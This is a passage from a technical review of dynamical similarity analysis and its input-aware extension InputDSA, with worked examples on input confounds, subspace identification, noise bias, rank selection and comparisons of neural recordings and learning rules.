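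Estimating even the distances between mean responses takes a lot of data. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) proves that the worst-case error of the standard Procrustes estimate falls as the inverse square root of the number of sampled conditions, so halving the error takes four times as many conditions. The paper's bounds imply that doubling the number of neurons requires two to four times as many conditions for the same accuracy. With few conditions and many neurons, the alignment also fits chance correlations, which makes very different networks look too similar. These results do not cover noise covariances, but computing the causal distance involves fitting even more rotations, one for each time step in addition to $Q$.

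The causal distance also separates many systems that a conjugacy test would treat as the same. Doubling all of a network's activity is a linear conjugacy, but it changes the distance, as does any nonlinear bending of the state space that a rotation cannot undo. The distance between two identical circuits can also be nonzero if one starts responding five steps later.

With $\alpha = 2$, the distance ignores some differences in input that can affect DSA. Suppose two copies of a linear circuit have the same noise but receive different inputs, and each copy's input is identical on every trial. Their means differ but their covariances do not, so the distance is zero. If the inputs vary from trial to trial, that variation contributes to the covariance, and the distance cannot distinguish it from noise generated inside the circuit.

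## Separating a network's own dynamics from its inputs

A recording of activity alone cannot distinguish changes that a network generated itself from changes that its inputs caused. If the analyst has also recorded the inputs, a single model can estimate both effects. InputDSA (Huang et al., ICLR 2026) adds such a model to DSA.

### What an omitted input does to the fit

Consider a network with one variable,

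$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + b\,u(t),$$

and suppose that each input resembles the one before it, so that $u(t+1)$ is $\rho\,u(t)$ plus fresh noise. If we leave out the input and regress $x(t+1)$ on $x(t)$ alone, the estimate of $a$ approaches

$$\hat a = a + b\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,u)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)} = \frac{a+\rho}{1+a\rho}.$$

The current state depends on earlier inputs, which resemble the current input, so the state's estimated coefficient includes part of the input's effect. With $a = 0.5$, the estimate is 0.5 if $\rho = 0$ but 0.8 if $\rho = 0.5$. Two identical networks receiving inputs with these two values of $\rho$ would therefore look as different as the contractions $x \to 0.5x$ and $x \to 0.8x$. Making $b$ smaller does not reduce the error unless the network also has noise of its own.

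Delays do not solve the problem. With two delays, the fit approaches

$$x(t+1) = (a+\rho)\,x(t) - a\rho\,x(t-1),$$

which has the eigenvalues $a$ and $\rho$. Exchanging $a$ and $\rho$ leaves this rule unchanged. A network that decays by a factor of 0.5 and receives an input with $\rho = 0.8$ therefore produces the same kind of activity as a network with a factor of 0.8 and an input with $\rho = 0.5$.

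*Modeling and dissociation of intrinsic and input-driven neural population dynamics underlying behavior* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2024) shows the same confusion in a more realistic setting. The study simulated a brain that moved a cursor to targets in three tasks. The brain's internal dynamics were the same in all three, but methods that ignored the targets estimated different dynamics for each. In the task where the targets went around a circle in order, the estimated frequency was close to the dominant frequency of the target sequence, about 0.2 Hz.

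### DMD with control

The simplest remedy is to include the input in the regression. Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, fit the rule $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)$. As in ordinary DMD, the columns of $X$ and $Y$ contain measurements and their successors. The corresponding inputs go in the columns of a third matrix, $\Upsilon$, and the estimate is

$$\begin{pmatrix} A & B \end{pmatrix} = Y \begin{pmatrix} X \\ \Upsilon \end{pmatrix}^{+}.$$

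*The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (Colbrook, 2023) repeats an earlier test. Five damped oscillations, spread over a 128 × 128 grid, received random input for 400 steps. DMD with control recovered their spatial patterns almost to numerical precision. Plain DMD distorted the patterns and found some that grew over time, although all the true ones decayed.

The test favours the method because the analyst measures 16,384 values from a system with only ten state dimensions. Proctor and colleagues recommend the method for cases like this, where measurements far outnumber the dimensions of the dynamics. An electrode array in a large circuit may record fewer values than the circuit's dynamics have dimensions.

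To see what goes wrong, suppose that we record neuron 1 but not neuron 2 in the network

$$x_1(t+1) = 0.5x_1(t) + x_2(t), \qquad x_2(t+1) = 0.8x_2(t) + u(t),$$

where the input is random and uncorrelated in time. The input reaches neuron 1 only through neuron 2, a step late. When DMD with control regresses $x_1(t+1)$ on $x_1(t)$ and $u(t)$, it therefore returns $b = 0$, as if the input had no effect, although nothing else drives the network. It also returns $a = 0.93$, which matches neither of the true eigenvalues, 0.5 and 0.8.

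The missing information is in the past. Eliminating $x_2$ from the two equations gives

$$x_1(t+1) = 1.3x_1(t) - 0.4x_1(t-1) + u(t-1),$$

so a regression that included earlier activity and earlier inputs would recover the correct rule from noiseless data. Measurement noise in the earlier activity would bias its coefficients, however.

### Subspace identification

Subspace identification uses the same past values but first estimates the hidden state, and only then fits $A$ and $B$. According to *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026), the estimator at the core of InputDSA is N4SID, a subspace algorithm that Van Overschee and De Moor published in 1994. It has four main steps:

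1. For each time $t$, stack the recent activity and recent inputs in a vector $z_p$. Stack the activity from $t$ onwards in a second vector, $y_f$, and the inputs from $t$ onwards in a third, $u_f$.
2. Fit $y_f \approx L z_p + M u_f$ by regression over all times, and keep only $L z_p$, the part of the future activity that the past predicts.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of the matrix whose columns are these predictions, and keep the $r$ strongest components. Their values at time $t$ are the estimated state.
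4. Regress the state at each step on the previous state and input to obtain $A$ and $B$.

In a linear system with measured activity $y = Cx$, the activity $k$ steps ahead is $CA^k x(t)$ plus the effects of inputs that arrive from $t$ onwards. Step 2 removes the effects of those inputs and leaves weighted sums of the current state. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) describes this step as an oblique projection of the future activity onto the past, along the future inputs.

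In the example, the recorded neuron's next three values, starting with the current one, are

$$x_1, \qquad 0.5x_1 + x_2, \qquad 0.25x_1 + 1.3x_2 + u,$$

with everything on the right evaluated at time $t$. Once step 2 has removed $u$, all three are combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Step 3 therefore finds exactly two nonzero singular values, which reveals that the system has two state variables although we recorded only one.

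*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* compares plain DMD with N4SID on simulated linear systems. When the true dominant eigenvalue was 0.60, the DMD estimate rose from 0.60 with no input to 0.67 with the strongest input, while the N4SID estimate stayed at 0.60 throughout.

Vahidi and colleagues developed a version of subspace identification that first estimates the part of the state related to behaviour. They applied it to motor and premotor recordings from three monkeys in two cursor tasks, using the target positions as the input. The behaviour-related dynamics were largely similar across animals and tasks. Methods that left out either the inputs or the behaviour did not reveal this similarity.

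### A distance with a closed-form solution

After the fit, each network has two matrices, $A$ and $B$. InputDSA combines them in a controllability matrix,

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} B & AB & A^2B & \cdots \end{pmatrix}.$$

If a network at rest receives a single pulse of size 1 on one input channel, its state is the matching column of $B$ one step later, the matching column of $AB$ two steps later, and so on. Each column of $K$ is therefore the network's response to a pulse on one channel, a given number of steps later.

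If we rotate the state by an orthogonal matrix $C$, then $A$ becomes $CAC^\top$ and $B$ becomes $CB$. The factors $C^\top C$ cancel in every product, so $A^kB$ becomes $CA^kB$ and the whole table becomes $CK$. The distance is

$$d = \min_{C \in O(r)} \|K_1 - CK_2\|_F.$$

Here $C$ appears once, whereas it appears twice in DSA's distance, so this is the ordinary Procrustes problem. As *Towards Optimal Transport with Global Invariances* (2018) stresses, that problem requires paired columns. The columns of $K_1$ and $K_2$ are paired because each belongs to a particular input channel and delay, provided that both networks have the same channels. A singular value decomposition of $K_1K_2^\top$ therefore gives the best alignment directly, with no iterative search. By a formula that *Quotient Dynamics, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Positive Quadratic Networks* (2026) proves, the squared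 distance is

$$d^2 = \|K_1\|_F^2 + \|K_2\|_F^2 - 2\|K_1K_2^\top\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values.

For example, with three columns, $x \to 0.5x + u$ has $K = (1,\ 0.5,\ 0.25)$ and $x \to 0.8x + u$ has $K = (1,\ 0.8,\ 0.64)$. The distance between them is 0.49. The network $x \to 0.5x + 2u$ decays at the same rate as the first but responds twice as strongly, and its distance from the first is 1.15. An analyst can find out whether a difference lies in the internal dynamics or in the response to inputs by using the best $C$ to compare the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately.

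The controllability matrix $K$ describes only the directions that the input can reach. Suppose two networks each have two unconnected neurons, and the input drives only the first. If the second neuron decays by a factor of 0.9 in one network and 0.1 in the other, $K$ is the same for both and the distance is zero. Comparing the $A$ matrices separately might not reliably reveal the difference, because $K$ doesn't determine how to align directions that the input never reaches.

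The scaling of the state matters too. N4SID determines the state only up to an invertible change of coordinates, and an orthogonal $C$ cannot undo a change of scale. Suppose the analyst scales each state to unit variance and the network is $x \to 0.5x + u$, with an input uncorrelated in time. The fitted $b$ is then 0.87 when the input's standard deviation is 1 and 0.43 when it is 2. The same network appears to respond half as strongly because it received a stronger input. Scaling the inputs to unit variance too would remove this discrepancy, but it would also hide real differences in $b$.

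### Tests with hidden neurons and imperfect inputs

Huang and colleagues tested InputDSA on simulated systems with 20 state dimensions, of which they observed only 2. They scored how well each method grouped similar systems, using the silhouette coefficient introduced earlier:

| What the method compared | InputDSA | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dynamics | 0.94 | 0.60 (plain DMD) |
| Response to inputs | 0.83 | 0.19 (DMD with control) |

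A score of 0.94 means roughly that systems in the same group are 6% as far apart as systems in neighbouring groups. At 0.19, the figure is 81%, so the groups are barely distinct. The poor result for DMD with control is expected from the two-neuron example, since most of the input's effect reaches the observed dimensions late and through hidden dimensions.

Researchers rarely know a circuit's exact input. Huang and colleagues report that InputDSA still worked with noisy data, and that replacing unknown inputs with surrogates did not greatly worsen the similarity estimates. A surrogate could be the sound an animal heard, used in place of the signals that reached the recorded area.

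Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. For example, suppose the system is $x \to 0.5x + u$ with $\rho = 0.5$, and the recorded input contains measurement noise with the same variance as the input itself. A regression on the state and the noisy input then gives $a = 0.67$ and $b = 0.44$ instead of 0.5 and 1. The error in $a$ is about half as large as when we ignore the input, which gives $a = 0.8$.

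Surrogates cause a different problem if another circuit processes the signal before it reaches the recorded area. In the two-neuron example, the hidden neuron could belong to an upstream brain area. N4SID would still return the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.8, and the analyst could not tell that 0.8 came from outside the recorded area. If two recordings share the same upstream processing, this may have little effect on a comparison between them.

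### Odour-tracking agents and feedback

Huang and colleagues also compared 15 recurrent networks trained to track odours. The successful networks had similar input-driven dynamics, but their intrinsic dynamics did not differ significantly from those of the other networks. This suggests that success depended more on how the networks responded to sensory input than on how their activity evolved without it. With only 15 networks, however, the test could have missed a moderate difference in intrinsic dynamics.

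*Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to find the source of a simulated odour plume. Each agent has a recurrent network of 64 units that receives the local odour concentration and two components of the wind velocity. The agent meets the odour only now and then because the plume consists of separate puffs that drift with the wind. Two agents that take different paths therefore receive different inputs, so a method that ignores inputs could not compare them fairly.

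The task also creates a difficulty for InputDSA because the input depends partly on the network's own state. The agents sense the wind relative to their heading, so every turn changes the next input.

Feedback can hide a system's own dynamics, as in an example from Proctor and colleagues. A variable $x$ would grow by a factor of 1.5 at each step on its own, but a controller supplies the input $u = -x$, so $x$ halves instead. Suppose an analyst models the next value of $x$ as $ax + bu$. If the analyst knows that $b = 1$, subtracting the input's effect recovers $a = 1.5$. If $b$ is unknown, every pair with $a - b = 0.5$ fits the data exactly. The pseudoinverse picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is $a = 0.25$ and $b = -0.25$ rather than the true values of 1.5 and 1.

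Real feedback is seldom so exact. Random puffs and changes of wind give the agents some input that their own movements did not cause, which the regression can use. But *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* found that when the input in a simulation depended strongly on the state, N4SID's eigenvalue estimates became unreliable and could exceed 1. The results for the agents would be more convincing if researchers repeated the comparison with the same prerecorded inputs for every network.

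### Rats before and after a decision

Huang and colleagues' main test on brain activity used recordings from rats that accumulated evidence for a choice. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, studied such a task, in which a rat hears clicks at random times from its left and right, then turns to the side that had more. They recorded from the frontal cortex and striatum of 12 rats and fitted a nonlinear model of the dynamics. Early in a trial, the clicks mostly determined how the activity changed, and later the network's own dynamics did. They interpreted this transition as the moment when the rat commits to a choice, and estimated its time on individual trials. Clicks affected the choice only if they came before that time.

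Random clicks suit InputDSA because the input has to vary. If $x \to 0.5x + u$ receives a constant input of 1, its state settles at 2, and every model $x \to ax + bu$ with $2a + b = 2$ then fits equally well. Clicks at irregular times make it possible to separate $a$ from $b$, because the activity just after a click reflects the input and the activity between clicks reflects the network's own dynamics.

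With InputDSA, Huang and colleagues found that controllability fell by a median of 47.6% after commitment. The usual measure of controllability is the Gramian,

$$W = BB^\top + ABB^\top A^\top + A^2BB^\top (A^2)^\top + \cdots,$$

which equals $KK^\top$ if $K$ continues indefinitely. A large eigenvalue of $W$ marks a direction in which inputs can easily move the state. (Huang and colleagues state the reverse in one sentence, but this is the standard interpretation.)

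For one variable, $W = b^2/(1-a^2)$, so controllability depends on how long a response lasts as well as on its initial size. If $a$ is unchanged, a 47.6% fall in $W$ requires $b$ to fall by 28%. If activity became more persistent after commitment, $b$ must have fallen further. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* reports such a change in recordings that Luo and colleagues had published, with the dominant eigenvalue rising from about 0.90 to 0.93. In a one-variable circuit with constant $b$, that rise would increase $W$ by 41%. Controllability therefore probably fell because the response to the clicks weakened, as Luo and colleagues' model implies.

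In the same reanalysis, the input explained more of the variance in the next state after commitment (7.4%) than before it (5.5%). This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. The input was mainly the running difference between left and right clicks, which tends to grow during a trial, and a larger input can explain more variance even if the response to each unit of it is weaker.

The 47.6% is hard to interpret for two reasons, the first of which is how commitment is timed. Luo and colleagues infer the moment of commitment from neural activity, using a model whose decision variable stops responding to clicks at that moment. Aligning recordings to these inferred times therefore builds in some loss of sensitivity to clicks. The behavioural result is stronger evidence that the times mark a real event.

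Huang and colleagues also preprocessed the neural activity, using Isomap to reduce it to three dimensions before fitting the operators. Isomap links each activity pattern to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between any two patterns along the shortest chain of links. It then assigns each pattern three coordinates so that straight-line distances match these chain distances as closely as possible. If the activity lies on a curved surface, Isomap can flatten it, which may make the dynamics easier to describe with a matrix.

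If Isomap flattens the activity before the model is fitted, the fitted $A$ and $B$ describe motion in the flattened coordinates, not firing rates. A click that always adds the same pattern of firing may shift the Isomap coordinates by different amounts in different places. If the average shift changes after commitment, the change could therefore be partly due to where the activity is on the surface. Linear reduction has risks too. When *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* applied N4SID to eight principal components of a simulated network instead of its full state, the eigenvalue estimates became unreliable. Repeating the rat analysis with several dimensions and with a linear method would be a useful check.

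### Inputs that change the rule

InputDSA assumes that inputs add to the state, but some inputs instead change how the state evolves. Suppose a network follows $x \to (0.5 + 0.3u)\,x$ plus noise, where $u$ is 0 or 1 at random. The input changes how quickly activity decays but doesn't push it in any particular direction. A linear fit returns $b = 0$ and $a = 0.65$, the average of the two decay factors, so it doesn't detect the input's effect. Luo and colleagues' nonlinear model allows the effect of a click to depend on the current state, and *BRAID* presents another nonlinear method for separating intrinsic from input-driven activity.

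More flexible models do not always separate a network's dynamics from its inputs. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* compares linear models of prefrontal activity in a task where the relevant evidence depended on context. Models in which context changed only $A$, only $B$, or both all explained the data. They predict different responses to perturbations of the circuit's activity or inputs, so a perturbation experiment could distinguish them.

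Even a correct $A$ does not show that a circuit is recurrent. In a chain of neurons where each one excites only the next, the current state predicts the next state without a feedback loop. The eigenvalues of such a chain are all zero, but in a simulation for *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, N4SID returned a dominant eigenvalue of about 0.5. The "intrinsic dynamics" that InputDSA compares can include signals that merely pass through the recorded population.

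## Estimation error, noise and the choice of settings

Unrecorded inputs can cause errors in a fitted operator, as can measurement noise, the rank, the delays, the sampling rate and the number of trials. Two recordings of the same network can therefore have a DSA distance well above zero, so an analyst has to know how large these errors can be before attributing a distance to a difference between the networks.

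### How measurement noise biases the fit

Suppose that a network follows $x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t)$, where $w$ is random noise inside the network. We measure $y(t) = x(t) + \eta(t)$, where $\eta$ is fresh measurement noise with a quarter of the variance of $x$. With enough data, regressing $y(t+1)$ on $y(t)$ gives

$$\hat a = 0.9 \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \operatorname{Var}(\eta)} = \frac{0.9}{1.25} = 0.72.$$

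Measurement noise makes the predictor more variable without making it more informative, so the regression gives it less weight. The internal noise $w$ causes no bias, because it is unrelated to the current state. Activity takes almost seven steps to halve in the network but about two in the fitted model. If a second recording of the same network has measurement noise of only 5%, the fitted coefficient is 0.86, and the two recordings appear to come from networks with different decay rates.

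A longer recording does not eliminate the error that measurement noise causes in ordinary DMD. Dawson, Hemati and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise*, simulated a two-variable system that oscillates without decaying and added measurement noise. As they lengthened the recording, the error first fell and then levelled off. Noise generally makes a system look more stable than it is, so a sustained oscillation appears to die away.

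Pooling more trials has the same limit. Averaging the trials before the fit does reduce the bias, and Dawson and colleagues recommend it for ordinary DMD. But it also removes the fluctuations that distinguished the matched decision circuits, so averaging is suitable only when the average contains the dynamics of interest.

Recording many neurons helps if they share a signal. Suppose 20 neurons all carry $x$, each with its own measurement noise equal to 25% of the signal variance. The strongest pattern across them is their average, in which the noise falls to 1.25% of the signal variance. The fitted coefficient is then 0.89. Delays can help in a similar way. When Dawson and colleagues added time-shifted copies of the measurements and kept only the two strongest patterns, the bias shrank as the number of copies grew.

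Shrinking the whole fitted matrix uniformly does not change the angular form of the DSA distance, but noise shrinks the weak patterns in the matrix more than the strong ones. For example, a network might have two steady oscillations, one with ten times the variance of the other. If the noise variance is a quarter of the weaker oscillation's, the fit multiplies the stronger rotation by 0.98 and the weaker by 0.80. The angular distance between the noisy recording and a noiseless recording of the same network is 0.10, as large as the distance between two noiseless rotations whose speeds differ by almost 6 degrees per step.

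### Corrections and their assumptions

Several corrections exist, but some assume that the network has no internal noise. The table shows the results of five estimators on the one-variable example with unlimited data. The true coefficient is 0.9 throughout. In the first column of results, internal noise keeps the network active. In the second, the network has no internal noise and decays from random starting states.

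| Estimator | With internal noise | Decay from random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Correction with known noise variance | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Forward and backward fits combined | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Total least squares | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Instrumental variable | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The direct correction divides the estimate by the signal's share of the measured variance, here 0.8. It requires an accurate estimate of the noise variance.

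The forward–backward method also fits a model that runs backwards in time. Noise makes this backward model decay too quickly as well, so its inverse decays too slowly. Taking the geometric mean of the forward model and this inverse roughly cancels the errors. Total least squares allows for noise in both the current and the next measurement, whereas ordinary regression allows for it only in the next. In Dawson and colleagues' test on the oscillating system, all three corrections removed the bias, and the forward–backward and total least squares methods also made the estimates less variable. *De-Biasing the Dynamic Mode Decomposition for Applied Koopman Spectral Analysis* (2015) cautions that total least squares can be less numerically stable.

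When the noise is internal, the forward–backward method and total least squares treat the network's own fluctuations as measurement error. Both then return 1, which would make a leaky circuit look like a perfect integrator. The problem is worse in DSA because whitening equalizes the variances. For a long recording with constant statistics, total least squares then always returns an orthogonal matrix, which removes all decay rates from the comparison.

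An instrumental variable is a quantity that is correlated with the true predictor but not with its measurement error. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Algorithms for Linear System Identification under Noisy Observations*, use the previous measurement. For a network without inputs, the estimate is

$$\hat A = \Big(\sum_t y(t+1)\,y(t-1)^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_t y(t)\,y(t-1)^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

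The noise at different times is independent, so it averages out of both sums. In the example, the ratio is $0.81/0.9 = 0.9$. If the true matrix is stable and invertible, the error provably shrinks as the inverse square root of the recording's length.

With delay vectors, the previous measurement no longer works as an instrument, because consecutive vectors share most of their entries and so share noise. With 75 delays, the instrument must come from at least 75 steps back to share no noise with the current vector. In the one-variable network, states that far apart have a correlation of only 0.0004, and an instrument that weak requires a great deal of data. *Data-Driven Covariance Steering with Output Feedback* (2026) notes that even in a more favourable setting, instrumental variables perform poorly on small samples and use data less efficiently than total least squares.

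If no correction is suitable, the analyst can add noise to the cleaner recording to make the biases more similar. Both recordings in the example would then give 0.72, which is wrong but does not make them look different from each other.

### Selecting the rank

If the rank is too low, the fit omits part of the dynamics. If it is too high, the fit includes patterns that are mostly noise, which whitening amplifies.

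*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* automates the choice with singular value hard thresholding, a rule from random matrix theory. The rule keeps every component whose singular value exceeds a threshold and discards the rest. For an $n \times n$ matrix with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each entry, the threshold is

$$\tau = \frac{4}{\sqrt3}\sqrt{n}\,\sigma \approx 2.31\sqrt{n}\,\sigma.$$

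If $n = 100$ and $\sigma = 1$, noise alone produces singular values up to about 20, and the threshold is 23.1. A component at 21 probably contains some signal, but noise has distorted its direction so much that keeping it would make the reconstruction worse. When $\sigma$ is unknown, the threshold for a square matrix is 2.86 times the median singular value. The constant is different for other matrix shapes.

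In one test, the rule recovered a rank of 3 for a Lorenz system observed through 128 channels. This matches the system's three variables, so the rule removed the redundancy among the channels. But no three-dimensional linear model can reproduce the system's chaotic motion, so the right rank for denoising may be too low for prediction. The fastDSA paper distinguishes these two objectives and tests how well models at the selected rank forecast time series. The threshold also assumes that noise is independent across matrix entries, which is not true of a Hankel matrix because it repeats each measurement in many entries.

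An automatically selected rank still depends on the quality of the data. In the noisiest version of the ring attractor experiment, the selected rank dropped to 29 because more components fell below the threshold. Two recordings of one network at different noise levels could therefore get different ranks.

DSA cannot compare matrices of different sizes directly, because an orthogonal $C$ has to map one set of coordinates onto the other. FastDSA therefore fits both recordings at the larger of their two estimated ranks. This keeps every component that passed the threshold in either recording, but it adds components to the lower-rank recording's fit that the rule had classified as noise. It also makes a network's fit depend on which network it is compared with. If three networks have estimated ranks of 10, 10 and 40, the first is fitted at rank 10 when compared with the second and at rank 40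 when compared with the third, so the proof of the triangle inequality no longer applies. Fitting every network at the largest rank in the collection avoids this.

Another way to choose settings is to test how well the model predicts held-out data. *A multichannel generalization of the HAVOK method* (2025) fits models of many ranks to 70% of a recording and simulates the remaining 30%. It scores each rank by combining the simulation's accuracy with the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of a fitted matrix, which measures the model's sensitivity to small errors.

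Software can also change the rank without the analyst noticing. The notebook by Ostrow and Murphy lets the user set the rank directly, by a threshold on the singular values or by a percentage of variance to explain. The percentage option keeps one component too few. If the first two components explain 60% and 25% of the variance and the user asks for 80%, the code keeps only the first.

### Spurious eigenvalues

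Delays reduce the noise bias in the one-variable example, but they also add eigenvalues that the network does not have. With two delays and 25% measurement noise, the fit has eigenvalues of 0.84 and −0.32. The first is much closer to the true value of 0.9 than the earlier estimate of 0.72. The second corresponds to activity that changes sign at every step, and it arises only because of the noise.

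Residual checks, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' KoopSTD method, are meant to remove such eigenvalues. *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) discards eigenvalues whose relative residual exceeds a chosen tolerance. In the example, the eigenvalue 0.84 has a relative residual of 0.54 and the eigenvalue −0.32 has one of 0.95, so a tolerance of 0.7 would keep only 0.84, which is the correct one.

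This success is less impressive than it looks. In a long recording whose statistics do not change, an eigenfunction has the same variance at successive steps, and the regression error is uncorrelated with its current value. The squared residual is therefore always

$$1 - |\lambda|^2.$$

A tolerance of 0.7 removes every eigenvalue with a magnitude below 0.71, including those of genuine patterns that decay quickly. The check is more informative for activity that settles from many starting states, because a rapidly decaying pattern can then have a residual of zero.

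Filtering eigenvalues by a residual threshold also does not improve the approximation or find accurate eigenvalues that the fit missed, as *ResKoopNet* points out. DSA compares whole matrices, so an analyst who removes eigenvalues has to rebuild the matrices at a common rank before aligning them.

### The settings of the original experiments

*Beyond Geometry* used different settings in almost every experiment. The last column gives the number of free parameters in the search for the best rotation, which is $r(r-1)/2$ at rank $r$.

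| Experiment | Delays | Rank | Alignment parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory (flip-flop) | 75 | 100 | 4,950 |
| Decision circuits with matched averages | 100 | 50 | 1,225 |
| Warping a ring | 10 | 1,000 | 499,500 |
| Cutting a ring into a line | 10 | 100 | 4,950 |
| Learning rules, first setting | 4 | 45 | 990 |
| Learning rules, second setting | 100 | 500 | 124,750 |

Some variation in settings is reasonable, because the systems differ in size, speed and noise. But the two ring experiments were meant to show complementary properties of DSA, and they used different ranks. They show that DSA can ignore warping at rank 1,000 and detect a cut at rank 100, but not that it can do both at the same rank.

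How much the settings matter depends on the system. The rank had little effect on the warped contractions of Godara and colleagues, but poorly chosen settings could make DSA fail on the decision models of Nejatbakhsh and colleagues. Godara and colleagues also point out that DSA discards the information about which lags the singular value decomposition selected. Two matrices of the same rank can therefore describe different observables, a form of the dictionary dependence discussed earlier.

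This freedom makes it easy to find a desired result. An analyst who tries five numbers of delays, five ranks, two forms of preprocessing and two forms of the distance has 100 possible analyses. If two groups of networks do not differ, an average of five of those analyses will be significant at the 5% level. Even careful studies tune their settings. Guilhot and colleagues used 33 delays spaced six steps apart, so each delay vector covered 193 time steps. They chose these values because this combination gave the best gap in dissimilarity. They then used a gap of this kind to compare DSA with CKA and Procrustes distance, which have no delays to tune, so the comparison may have favoured DSA.

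### Sampling rate, trials and preprocessing

The entries of a fitted matrix depend on the sampling rate, as explained in the discussion of SGOT. Germain and colleagues sampled a system of two oscillators at different rates and compared each version with the original, which was sampled at 200 samples per second. Of the six distances they tested, only SGOT and the one based on eigenspaces alone stayed low and nearly constant. They did not test DSA, but its distance is computed from the matrix entries, so it may also change with the sampling rate.

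Both recordings need the same sampling rate, and the choice of rate affects the measured distance. Oscillations at 2 and 4 Hz have an angular distance of 0.126 at 100 samples per second, but only 0.013 at 1,000, because the signals change very little in the millisecond between samples. At very high rates, every fitted matrix is close to the identity and all networks look similar. Ostrow and Murphy's code lets the user fit predictions several steps ahead, which enlarges the differences without discarding samples.

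The number of trials also affects the score. A trial of 100 steps with 75 delays supplies only 25 transitions, and the fitted matrix at rank 100 has 10,000 entries. Suppose that two recordings of the same network provide $N_1$ and $N_2$ transitions, and that the model leaves a fraction $q$ of the variance in whitened coordinates unexplained. Random estimation error alone then produces a distance of roughly

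$$r\sqrt{q\left(\frac{1}{N_1} + \frac{1}{N_2}\right)}$$

before alignment, which can reduce it somewhat. At rank 20 with $q = 0.2$, the distance is 0.4 if both recordings have 1,000 transitions and 0.94 if one has only 100. A brain area with few trials could therefore look unlike every model. Doubling the rank doubles the error unless the analyst has four times as many transitions.

Researchers often reduce a recording to its principal components before embedding it. This removes noise but, like truncating the Hankel matrix, can discard weak patterns that matter. The best way to reduce the data is uncertain even for linear systems. *De-Biasing the Dynamic Mode Decomposition for Applied Koopman Spectral Analysis* warns that patterns computed from the current measurements alone may retain noise, and it uses the current and next measurements together. Dawson and colleagues instead reduced the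 data before applying total least squares, which gave more accurate eigenvalues in several examples.

The last source of error is the alignment search, which can stop too early. The software page of Ostrow and colleagues includes an example with 2,000 optimization steps, which may be too few at high rank. The error from stopping early also varies across pairs. Two halves of one recording share the same neurons, so their matrices may already be almost aligned when the search begins, while matrices from different networks are not. Stopping early can therefore make two networks with the same dynamics look different because their matrices started further from alignment.

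### A procedure for choosing and reporting settings

These errors cannot all be removed, but an analyst can limit them and measure what remains.

1. **Match the recordings.** Use the same sampling rate, preprocessing and number of transitions for every network, and make the noise levels as similar as possible.
2. **Choose the delays and rank by prediction on held-out trials.** Score only the newest entry of each delay vector, since with 75 delays the other 74 are copies. Predict far enough ahead to beat the guess that nothing changes. For an oscillation that turns by 1 degree per step, that guess already explains 99.97% of the variance one step ahead.
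3. **Check for noise bias separately.** Held-out prediction will not reveal it. In the one-variable example, the biased coefficient of 0.72 predicts the next noisy measurement better than the true value of 0.9.
4. **Fix the settings before comparing networks, then report a sweep.** The sweep should cover a range of delays and ranks around the chosen values, including those at which the result disappears.
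5. **Compute a split-half baseline.** Divide each network's trials into two halves, fit both and measure the distance between them. Use halves for the comparisons between networks too, so that all fits have the same amount of data. Apply a random rotation to one matrix in every pair before alignment, and repeat the search from several starting points.
6. **Compute a surrogate baseline.** Compare each real recording with a version of the other in which the time steps are in random order. Comparing two shuffled recordings with each other is no use, because with delays both fits mainly copy past values and the distance can be close to zero. Randomizing the phases of a recording's frequencies, with the same shifts in every channel, is a poor alternative. It preserves the correlations across time, which are all that the regression uses, so for a long recording with constant statistics the fitted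 matrix hardly changes.

Suppose two networks are 0.30 apart, halves of the same recording are 0.25 apart, and the shuffled recordings are 0.90 away. Most of the 0.30 could then be estimation error, and the analyst would need many such splits to show that the networks differ. If the split-half distance were 0.05, the same score would be good evidence that the fitted dynamics differ.

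## Comparisons of networks in training and of neural recordings

Researchers have applied dynamical similarity measures mostly to artificial networks, which they can retrain and record as often as they like. Some studies compare trained networks, and others compare training processes. Training is also a dynamical system, because a learning rule maps the current weights to the next ones, just as an update rule maps one activity pattern to the next.

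### Learning rules

Two learning rules can reach the same solution by different routes. *Beyond Geometry* illustrates this with the problem of minimizing $3x^2 + 2y^2$. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies $x$ by 0.4 and $y$ by 0.6 at each step, so both shrink steadily to zero. If we add momentum, so that each step also repeats 90% of the previous one, $x$ follows

$$x(t+1) = 1.3\,x(t) - 0.9\,x(t-1).$$

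Now $x$ overshoots zero and oscillates with a period of about eight steps, losing 5% of its amplitude at each step. Both rules end at the same minimum, but their fitted operators differ.

The first real test used data that Nayebi and colleagues published in 2020. The data track 21 summary statistics of weights and activity in convolutional networks during training under four learning rules. Two rules, Adam and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, follow the true gradient. The other two, feedback alignment and information alignment, use separate connections to carry error signals back through the network. The test fitted an operator with 4 delays and rank 45 to each of 50 datasets, built from random subsets of each rule's trajectories, and computed the DSA distances. A linear classifier identified the learning rule from these distances with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.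 Accuracy averaged 81% over a wide range of settings. Nayebi and colleagues' own linear classifier had reached about 55%.

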